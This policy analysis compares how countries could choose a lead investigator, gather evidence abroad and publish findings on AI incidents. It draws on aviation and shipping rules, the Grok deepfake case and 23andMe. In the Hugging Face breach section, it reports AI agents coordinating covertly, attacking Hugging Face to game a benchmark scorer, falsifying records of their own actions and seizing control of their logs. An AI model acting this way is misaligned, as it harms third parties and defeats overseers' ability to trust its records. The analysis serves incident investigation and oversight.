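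Two British regulators opened investigations. Ofcom, which enforces the country's online safety law, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. But the law did not let it include xAI or fully examine how standalone chatbots create illegal images, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains. The "Edit Image" button therefore took users from a service that Ofcom could investigate to one that it largely could not. The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened investigations into how X and xAI had handled personal data.

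In October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had by then fixed a fault in its age checks, which had little to do with the Grok reports. The investigation was still open.

The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It had worked closely with the regulator in Ireland, where X has its European company, to prepare them, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* notes. Once the Commission opens a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, national regulators lose their power to enforce the act over the same suspected breaches, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*. The EU thus had a working rule for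 choosing a lead, although the rule did not affect the French criminal case. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

Canada's privacy commissioner opened a case against both companies on 15 January and published findings on 11 June. The commissioner found that they had not obtained valid consent from the people in the pictures and had launched the feature without properly assessing its risks. For example, xAI had not separately assessed the @Grok account, which replies in public threads. The companies disputed the conclusions and refused to suspend the image tool, but accepted the commissioner's four other recommendations. The commissioner cannot issue orders or fines and would have to go to court to force the companies to comply, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

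In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November, almost eleven months after the companies noticed the problem. By then xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026) notes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that both lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations.

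These authorities heard or proposed different explanations. The companies told Canada that "adversarial users" had bypassed the safeguards. Virginia argued that the companies had left out standard safeguards to attract users. Prosecutors in Paris suspected a scheme to raise the share price, and the Canadian commissioner blamed poor preparation. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Each authority was examining whether the companies had broken a particular law, so none was responsible for testing all the explanations against the same evidence, as a safety investigation would.

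Accounts differ on how far the January fix reached. According to Just Security, xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal, but the companies told Canada that the block covered all users. A single investigation could have settled this by testing Grok from several countries on the same day.

### Letting the place of harm or the developer's country decide

The country where the harm happened has the strongest reason to find the cause. It also has the victims, the witnesses and the power to stop local use of the system. When the harm happened in only one country, it is hard for any other country to make a stronger case for leading the investigation.

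The Grok case had dozens of such countries, and no obvious tie-breaker works. Choosing the country with the most victims would require figures that xAI could not produce. Choosing the first country to act would reward haste, and might have handed the case to the Paris prosecutor, whose job is to establish guilt.

Canada's legal reasoning suggests that more legal precision about location would not help in choosing a lead country. To establish jurisdiction, the commissioner needed a "real and substantial connection" between the companies and Canada. Both companies had paying users there and moved personal data across the border. Under an earlier Canadian court decision, a website's owner needs no physical presence in the country, because online communication happens "both here and there". This is a sensible test of whether a country may investigate, but most countries with Grok users could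 pass an equivalent test, so it can't be used to choose among them.

Giving the lead to the developer's country would nearly always identify a single country, and it would put the investigators close to the engineers and the training records. But that country may have little motive to investigate thoroughly, because few of the victims may live there and the company may be an important employer or a strategic asset. The drafters of the aviation rules considered the same trade-off and decided against giving the lead to the State of design. That State can ask to take over only if the State of occurrence fails to act, and the States of registry and of the operator come before it.

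Under this rule, the United States would have led the Grok investigation. The lawsuits there came from individual states and relied on other people's investigations, so there is little sign that the United States would have been faster or better informed than Canada's inquiry was.

### Agreeing on a lead, as countries do for ships

Ships are a better precedent than aircraft for incidents with no obvious location. A ship may fly Panama's flag, have a Greek owner and a Filipino crew, and collide with a British ship off Singapore. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the country whose flag a ship flies must hold an inquiry into certain accidents on the high seas, including those that kill or seriously injure another country's nationals. The flag country must also cooperate with any inquiry the other country holds, as the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for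 shipping, explains.

IMO's *Code of the International Standards and Recommended Practices for a Safety Investigation*, adopted in 2008, turns this into a procedure for safety investigations. The flag State must make sure somebody investigates every "very serious" casualty, one that involves the loss of a ship, a death or severe environmental damage. If the accident happened in another country's waters, the flag State and the coastal State must consult and try to agree on who will investigate. If ships collide on the high seas, their flag States must do the same.

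Other countries can join as "substantially interested States". A country qualifies if, for example, its citizens died, its environment suffered significant damage or it holds important information. This definition is much looser than Annex 13's list of roles and would suit AI well, because the countries of the developer, adapter, deployer and host would all qualify through the information they hold. Nobody would have to decide which aviation role fits each country.

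Guidance from the US Coast Guard on an earlier version of the code lists the lead country's duties. The lead plans the investigation and runs its proceedings, keeps the interview records and other evidence, and writes a report that includes the other countries' views. It also gives the visitors reasonable practical support and makes sure the investigation follows local law.

Countries may still investigate separately, but those that do should share evidence and coordinate to avoid making conflicting demands on witnesses. That provision alone would have improved the Grok inquiries, in which the same two companies responded to authorities on several continents.

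The main weakness is that the code requires countries to consult but not to agree. When talks about a ship fail, the flag State must still ensure that an investigation takes place. An AI model has no flag State, so a failure to agree could leave an AI incident with many investigations or none. An AI version of the code would need its own fallback, such as a list of countries willing to lead, drawn up in advance.

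### Investigating jointly, as privacy regulators do

Two countries can also share the lead. Canada and the UK did this after a hacker broke into 23andMe, an American genetic testing company. Between April and September 2023, the hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to get into 18,222 accounts. A feature that matches relatives then exposed data on almost 7 million people, including about 319,000 in Canada and 155,600 in the UK.

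The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025) describes how the Canadian and UK privacy regulators investigated the company together. They already had a memorandum of understanding, which both countries' privacy laws allow. They announced the joint investigation on 10 June 2024, requested documents and interviewed key staff. In March 2025 they sent the company one preliminary report with the reasons for their provisional findings, Canada's recommendations and the UK's provisional requirements. The company replied in writing and at a British hearing in April, and the two commissioners presented their conclusions together on 17 June.

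The regulators shared the facts, but each applied its own country's laws. Both found that 23andMe had protected its customers' data badly and sent incomplete notices of the breach. The UK fined the company £2.31 million (ICO, *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data*, 2025), but Canada had no power to impose a similar penalty (CP24, *Joint investigation from Canada and UK says 23andMe failed*, 2025). Countries with very unequal powers can evidently run one inquiry, as long as they don't have to agree on the consequences.

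Working together also exposed a gap in what 23andMe had told the British regulator. In December 2023, the company told Canada that the hacker had obtained some customers' raw DNA data. It did not send the British regulator the same update until 24 June 2024, two weeks after the joint investigation became public, and said the omission was unintentional. Regulators who work alone may never learn that a company has told another country more.

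The arrangement still had limits. The joint inquiry took a year from announcement to findings, partly because 23andMe was slow to reply, and the company withheld its forensic report and some incident logs as legally privileged. The inquiry concerned compliance with privacy law, so it is a precedent for teamwork but not for a safety investigation. Most important, regulators that have an agreement to work together may not use it. When the Grok images appeared, six months after the 23andMe findings, the same two regulators opened separate cases, and Canada reported alone. Speed may have been a reason, because Canada finished in five months and described the matter as pressing.

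Joint teams also become harder to manage as they grow. Two regulators can draft a report together, but thirty would need one of them to chair the work, and that regulator's country would in effect be the lead.

### Three cases compared

The four rules can be tested on the Medicare breach, the Grok images and an invented case with an open-weight model. In the invented case, a French company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A Brazilian firm trains the model further on water-quality data and sells it as a system that controls chlorine levels. A utility in Mozambique runs the system on its own computers. The system misreads a sensor and adds too much chlorine, and hundreds of people fall ill.

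| Rule | Medicare breach | Grok images | Chlorine overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of harm | Australia | Dozens of countries, with no single lead | Mozambique |
| Developer's country | United States | United States | France, although the fault may come from the Brazilian adaptation |
| Agreed lead | Probably Australia | Open to negotiation; the EU or the UK would be plausible | Mozambique, or Brazil if Mozambique prefers |
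| Joint team | Australia and the United States | A core group, such as Canada, the UK and the EU | Mozambique and Brazil, with France helping on the original model |

Australia is the natural lead for the Medicare breach. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so the United States would hold two roles and be the only other essential participant. But if the breach shared a cause with incidents that OpenAI's agents caused in other countries, the countries concerned would do better to combine their investigations, and they would then face the same choice as in the Grok case.

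The chlorine case is the hardest for the developer's-country rule. The French company may not know that the Brazilian firm exists, and it has no logs from a computer in Mozambique. Ansari similarly argues that regulating AI through the large commercial providers is less effective once people run a model on their own hardware. Mozambique and Brazil together would hold most of the evidence. France would matter only if tests showed the same error in the original model.

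No single rule suits all three cases, but a combination could. If the harm is in one country, that country leads unless it delegates. If several countries suffered harm, they have a short fixed period, perhaps a week, to agree on a lead or a small joint team. If they don't agree in time, the first available country on the list drawn up in advance takes the case. The developer's, adapter's and deployer's countries always have a right to take part, but the developer's country leads only when the affected countries ask it to. The hosting country helps with its own part of the investigation.

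### Objections to the aviation analogy

Fiebig observes that anything connected to the internet is "basically everywhere", whereas a crashed aircraft is in one place. This counts against copying Annex 13's main rule unchanged. But many AI incidents have a location. The Medicare portal belonged to one government, and a poisoned patient is in a particular hospital. For other incidents, countries can choose a lead by consulting each other, as they do in shipping. Fiebig's tree would avoid this negotiation by sending the case up to a body that covers everyone, but the UN organisation at its top does not exist.

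Fiebig also warns that computer security produces far more incidents than aviation, too many for a system with only national bodies and one international organisation. AI would have the same problem if every failure required a lead country and a team of representatives. Countries would have to reserve the procedure for incidents that pass a threshold, such as the gates Gomez and colleagues propose, and handle the rest nationally.

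A rule based on the place of harm would sometimes put a country with no AI specialists in charge. Such a country could use another country's laboratory or delegate the work, as under Annex 13. Mozambique could ask a third country to test the chlorine model and still write the final report itself.

Investigators can also gather some technical evidence without the developer's help. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced an audit in February 2026 in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to study X and Grok on X. But Ofcom is large and well funded. A poorer country might have to delegate so much of the investigation that it led in name only. If it delegated to the developer's country, it would also lose the independence the rule was meant to protect.

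The Grok case gives some support to the fear that the developer's country will protect its industry. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the act less. But state authorities do not always side with the national government. Authorities in California, Virginia and Oregon took action against the companies involved, and a state attorney general has little reason to defend a firm that has harmed local residents.

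Annex 13's rules on disputed findings would help here. Under them, an American representative could append a technical disagreement to a report on Grok but could not delete the disputed passage. However, a government that cannot veto the report can still be slow to hand over evidence, whichever country leads the investigation.

A few countries, above all the United States and China, would be the State of design in nearly every case. This concentration alone would not make the system unworkable, since aviation investigations work even though the United States and France hold that role for most large airliners. It also helps, because officials who join many investigations are well placed to notice the same fault in different countries.

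Two conditions that make this tolerable in aviation are missing for AI. American investigators need French help when an Airbus crashes in the United States, so both countries gain by cooperating. Kenya and Mozambique develop no models that Americans depend on and have little to offer in return. Also, the American representative in an air accident investigation normally comes from the independent NTSB, which has no counterpart for AI. Creating one would be up to the Americans. Smaller countries could improve their bargaining position by choosing a common lead, as EU members in effect did when the Commission took over the case against X.

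## Obtaining logs, models and testimony held abroad

Most of the evidence in an AI investigation may be outside the country that leads it. After the Medicare breach, Australia had its own server records and could inspect the flaw in its portal. OpenAI, in California, had the agent's instructions, the record of its actions and the model. Australian officials could ask for these, but a safety investigator there had no clear legal way to demand them.

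### The evidence and how long it lasts

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How it disappears | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs: prompts, reasoning and tool calls | Developer or deployer | Companies delete logs on a schedule, and some vanish when an agent's temporary machine resets | What the agent did, and often why |
| Standing instructions and tool settings | Deployer | The next edit overwrites them | Whether the set-up caused the error |
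| The exact model version | Developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight | An update replaces it, or the developer withdraws it | Whether the event happens again under the same conditions |
| Training and monitoring records | Developer | Alerts expire; training records usually last longer | How the behaviour arose, and who could have noticed it |
| Staff accounts | Employees of the developer and deployer | Memories fade and people change jobs | What people knew and decided |
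| Server logs | The victim or its hosting company | Many organisations delete them after 30 or 90 days | What reached the victim's systems, independently of the developer |

Server logs are often the most urgent evidence to secure, because victims may not know that they need to keep them. If Services Australia had deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of 19 June would have disappeared by 19 July, before OpenAI had documented the breach. With a 90-day limit, it would have lasted until 17 September, two days after the agency confirmed the flaw and five days before OpenAI briefed officials on what its agent had done.

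The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. American state laws are vaguer. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep.

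### Why investigators need the exact model

A product's name doesn't identify a model precisely enough to test it. For example, the 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering did not change the model's name. To reproduce an event, investigators need the same weights, instructions, tools and sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses among likely words. They may also need a copy of the material the agent was using, such as a web page that has since changed.

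Even then, one replay proves little, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose the agent in the methotrexate case turns "weekly" into "daily" once in 1,000 prescriptions. Ten replays would almost certainly not show the error. Investigators would need about 3,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

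With enough replays, investigators could separate the possible causes by testing the old and new versions of the model, each with the old and new versions of the Singaporean firm's instructions. If the error rate rose with the new model under both sets of instructions, the update would be the likely cause. If it rose only when the new model had the new instructions, the likely cause would be the combination of the two changes, which neither company could have found alone.

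### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which outsiders examined this kind of evidence. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but many of them found a way to communicate, and several hundred attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The attack ended when Hugging Face cut off their access.

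OpenAI disclosed the breach later that month and published a technical report on 26 August. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to check its key findings and invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Both reports came out on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

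### METR's investigation

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI added the last question and chose the period METR would examine, 26 June to 13 July.

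METR received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on the prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The benchmark did contribute. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

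Access to the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's July account as agents breaking in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions more securely would therefore not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

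On the first two visits, METR's team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team didn't receive a set covering nearly all the agents on the message board until the third visit. If METR had not returned after the planned two days, its conclusions would have rested on a small sample that OpenAI had chosen.

Some of the evidence may also have been unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored their messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. The victim's records are therefore a valuable separate check, and Hugging Face's own account of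 when it shut the agents out matches the transcripts.

Another weakness was that the team delegated most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The team did so because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR caught several errors and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The team saw no sign that the model had lied, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

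OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, the main model under suspicion, and barred even its own researchers from using it. That was a reasonable precaution, and an encrypted model, unlike a deleted one, can at least be run later under controlled conditions. But METR could only read records of what the prototype had done, not test whether it would do it again.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes the cut. More worryingly, METR admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal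 right of access would not have had to worry about future invitations.

The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's agents were willing to do it. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. METR could not pursue this because the training was out of scope, as were the safeguards, the full extent of the breach and OpenAI's planned remedies. An accredited representative in an air accident investigation is entitled to all the relevant evidence, whereas METR was entitled only to what OpenAI had agreed to provide.

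### The EU AI Office's inquiry

The EU AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, has powers that METR lacked. OpenAI notified the Office of the Hugging Face breach, but the Office found the documents OpenAI volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had broken into three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

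The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although some accounts describe its actions as an investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected proceedings in December or January and said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation.

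The Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under Article 91, it can demand technical documents, and a company that sends incomplete or misleading ones risks a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff, and it has created a channel for confidential tips from tech workers, according to Fortune (2026).

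Whether these powers cover the Hugging Face breach is uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties that seem most relevant begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the prototype. The act also exempts research. Stanciuc's report includes the counterargument that the breach could show a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned whether the act applies to that stage.

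METR found that about one in twenty of the agents involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, so the Office could ask about that model's part in the attack even if the prototype turned out to be exempt. But that would give the Office a firm claim to only a small part of the evidence.

The Office's purpose, unlike METR's, is to find out whether the companies complied with the act, and it can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. OpenAI's lawyers will probably read every answer before it goes to Brussels, whereas METR's researchers could question engineers while OpenAI's own investigation was still going on.

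### Legal routes across borders

A government that wants evidence from a foreign developer has several routes, most of which lawmakers designed for the police.

| Route | Who may use it | Purpose | Likely wait | Open to a no-blame investigator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Anyone the company invites | Whatever the company agrees to | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Powers over companies that sell in the market | Regulators, such as the EU AI Office | Checking compliance | Weeks to months | Only if the regulator may share what it obtains |
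| Mutual legal assistance | Prosecutors and courts, through a central authority | Criminal cases | Often 6 to 24 months | No |
| The Budapest Convention's 24/7 network | Police and prosecutors in member countries | Preserving electronic evidence of crimes | Hours to days for preservation; disclosure takes longer | No |
| An agreement under the US CLOUD Act | Designated authorities in partner countries | Serious crime | Days to weeks | No |

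Voluntary access was the quickest way to get evidence in the Hugging Face case. METR was at OpenAI 16 days after the attack ended, while the EU was still assessing written answers in December. But a company may refuse to invite outside investigators.

A regulator that uses market powers may not be free to share what it learns. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU governments to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if a confidentiality arrangement is in place. Kenyan regulators, for example, could use evidence the Commission had obtained only if such an arrangement already existed. A separate safety investigator might not count as a regulator, and so might not be eligible to receive the evidence.

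Mutual legal assistance is slow because several offices must handle each request. An Australian prosecutor would send a request to Australia's central authority, which would forward it to the US Justice Department. American lawyers would check it and, if necessary, ask a judge to order the company to produce the evidence. The results would return by the same route. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found in 2014 that requests normally took six to 24 months.

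The requesting country may also have to show that the conduct is a crime in the other country, which is difficult when an AI agent acted on its own. The main American hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta observe that a breach by an autonomous agent may have no clear culprit. American officials could therefore conclude that the Medicare breach was not a crime under their law, regardless of how Australia classified it.

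The 24/7 network is meant to keep evidence from disappearing during this wait. Each member of the Budapest Convention has a contact point that can receive an urgent request at any hour and have data preserved for at least 60 days. The requesting country then applies for disclosure, usually through mutual legal assistance. Separating the two steps works well for evidence that could soon be lost, because the parties can argue about access after the data is safe.

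The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets a few countries avoid much of the delay. The United States can sign an agreement that lets a partner country's authorities send orders directly to American service providers. Britain has had such an agreement since 2022 and Australia since 2024. British officials expected theirs to cut waits of up to two years to weeks or days. Another part of the act lets American authorities demand data that American providers control, wherever it is stored. If an American cloud company ran the Finnish servers in the methotrexate case, US prosecutors might obtain files from them without asking Finland.

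Australia probably could not have used its agreement with the United States to get OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach. Orders under the agreement must concern a serious crime and may not target American people or companies. They also cover only data that a provider handles for its users, and these were OpenAI's records of its own experiment.

Australia has all three of the criminal routes in the table, more than most countries, but the officials who reviewed the breach could not use any of them. Safety investigators also cannot rely on the police to obtain evidence for them, because the country that provides it may forbid its use for any purpose not stated in the request.

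An American federal court can also order a person or company in its district to testify or produce documents for a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a European Commission competition case could qualify. A judge would probably refuse a safety investigator's request, however, because the investigator only explains what happened and recommends changes, whereas the Commission decides such cases.

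### Trade secrets, privacy and classified material

An investigator who gains access may still not see everything. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed figures about the transcripts and details of how it had trained the prototype. Developers have some reason to guard a model's raw reasoning, because a competitor could use it to train another model.

Supervised access on the company's premises is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets. METR's team read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI and took away its conclusions and a limited number of excerpts. A foreign investigator could work the same way, but the company should not make the final decision on what the published report leaves out. A court or an expert both sides accept could settle disputes about whether a passage contains a trade secret.

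But on-site work is expensive. METR could analyse its transcripts only because OpenAI gave it free computing and raised its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A poorer country would need the same help, and would then rely on the company under investigation for tools as well as data.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle when an agent deals with the public. The logs in the methotrexate case would contain Kenyan patients' names and diagnoses, and sending them to several governments would create a new risk for people the incident had already harmed. Investigators could replace the names with codes, or write a search that the deployer runs on its own computers under supervision and that returns only the relevant dosage errors. Sometimes the confidential material belongs to the victim. A full record of the Medicare agent's actions might include the government files it had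 retrieved, so Australia would have had its own reasons to limit who saw the record.

Military and intelligence secrets are harder to work around. A government could classify the records of a model its armed forces use, or of one with unusually dangerous abilities. The MH17 investigators faced a similar problem when they checked their findings against intelligence they could not publish. In an AI case, a security-cleared expert from the developer's country could run tests that the foreign investigators designed and report the results, but the investigators would then have to trust a government with an interest in the outcome.

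### Fear of liability

Because a candid account can end up in court, a company's lawyers may tell engineers to say little, or have its internal review done under legal privilege, as 23andMe did with its forensic report.

A safe harbour would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and cooperate. The protection is weaker across borders, because one country's promise doesn't bind another's courts. OpenAI might make a candid statement to an Australian investigator under an Australian safe harbour, then have it used against the company in a European enforcement case or an American lawsuit. Its lawyers would sensibly advise it to say only what it would be willing to tell regulators in the strictest country. Countries that take part in an investigation would need to agree beforehand that none of them will use protected statements to punish anyone, or pass them to someone who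 will.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the AI governance think tank published on 18 September 2026, draws on the Hugging Face case. California officials had said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The EU received a notice, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

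1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to trace an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
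7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third recommendation would do most to correct the weakness of METR's investigation, because under it OpenAI could not have declined an investigation or set its limits alone. The Decoder reports that METR itself wants companies to log incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

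Preservation is probably the easiest recommendation to apply across borders. A developer could keep a copy of the model, the settings and the logs without showing them to anybody, so the duty raises few questions about secrecy. The EU AI Act already imposes a narrow version of this duty for high-risk systems. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. For cross-border cases, an affected country would also need a way to trigger the duty, much as police do through the 24/7 network. The main cost is storage, so a sensible rule would require developers to keep everything for a short time and only records connected with a suspected incident for a long time.

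Tracing an agent to its operator would help investigators find out which company to ask. A victim's server may record only an internet address, which can belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, outside researchers found the activity before the company or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web. One solution is to sign an agent's internet traffic digitally so that a victim could trace it to the operator. The operator's network equipment would have to add the signature, because an agent that falsifies its own transcripts could not be trusted to identify itself. Criminals running open-weight models on their own computers would leave the signature out.

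### The American incident practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on control incidents, deals with some of the same problems. Three US agencies wrote it: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision.

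| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; make staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit the harm and shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

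The guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis, as Hoefer describes. METR's experience shows why the logs must be out of the agents' reach. The guidance also recommends routing any network access agents need through a monitored gateway, which would create a record separate from the agents' own transcripts. Developers should also set up a channel for outside reports. An agency such as Services Australia could then alert a developer to suspicious activity in its systems instead of waiting to be told.

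The guidance covers "uninstructed" actions but treats an agent that follows an attacker's hidden text as instructed, which could cause trouble for investigators. If a stranger had planted text in a patient's record in the methotrexate case, the poisonings would not primarily be a control incident. But nobody can tell an attack from a malfunction without examining the logs, so a company would have to preserve them before deciding whether the guidance applied.

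The practices could improve the evidence without making it easier to obtain from abroad. They are voluntary, and even a company that followed all ten would have no obligation to admit a foreign investigator. The developer should coordinate with a foreign victim as an affected party, but this would not give the victim a right to see the logs. Even the domestic arrangements are unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

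## Agreeing on findings, publishing them and checking the response

Once investigators have the evidence, the countries involved have to agree on what it shows, and somebody has to act on the findings. Annex 13 has rules for each step, but countries often don't follow them, and the same could happen with an AI procedure that copied those rules.

### The dispute over Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

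On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. False readings from a sensor had set off MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Ethiopia led the investigation, the United States took part as the country of design, and France's air accident agency, the BEA, read the flight recorders.

Ethiopia sent a draft of its report to the American investigators at the NTSB in 2021. They replied that it needed more coverage of human factors, such as how the crew responded to the emergency. Ethiopia revised the draft, but the NTSB found the changes insufficient and sent longer comments, according to AIN (2022), an aviation news service. Ethiopia published the final report on 23 December 2022 without those comments. Four days later the NTSB (2022) published them on its website and called this an "unusual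 step".

The NTSB (2023) then objected to several findings in the final report, including the cause of the sensor's failure. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The difference matters for prevention because only the Ethiopian explanation would give other airlines a reason to inspect their wiring.

The American and French agencies both said Ethiopia had ignored or suppressed information from the recorders, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Readers had some reason to distrust American comments that drew attention to the pilots, because Boeing is an American company. But the French agency made similar complaints, and France is home to Boeing's main competitor. The magazine agreed with Ethiopia that mistakes in design and certification had created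 the conditions for the crash.

Annex 13 entitled the United States to have its comments included in or attached to Ethiopia's report, but nobody could force Ethiopia to comply. The dissent reached the public anyway because the NTSB is well known and could publish it itself. A dissent from a small country's agency might have attracted far less notice.

### How many final reports appear

In November 2026 Mark Searle, safety director of IATA, the main airline trade association, told Reuters that only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules lead to a published final report (Claims Journal, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say*, 2026).

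Ryan (2026) explains in *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* that the figure is based on 268 accidents between 2018 and 2023, of which 140 had completed investigations. The accidents involved commercial passenger and cargo flights in turbine-powered aircraft of at least 12,540 pounds (about 5,700 kilograms), and also met IATA's own criteria. IATA made the count on 30 June 2024, according to the *Joint Position Paper* that IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, issued with six other aviation bodies. Reports on accidents from the second half of 2023 were not yet late, because those accidents were less than a year old. Other counts give different results.

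| Who counted, and when | What the count covers | Share with a final report |
|---|---|---|
| IATA, June 2024 | 268 accidents, 2018–2023 | 52% |
| IATA, first half of 2025 | 203 accidents, 2019–2023 | 58% |
| IATA, early 2026 | 203 accidents, 2019–2023 | 63% |
| Flight Safety Foundation, by 2025 | 448 accidents and serious incidents to aircraft above 5,700 kg, 2018–2022 | 36% |
| Flight Safety Foundation, February 2026 | Airline accidents, 2020–2024 | About 58%, but 41% for fatal accidents |

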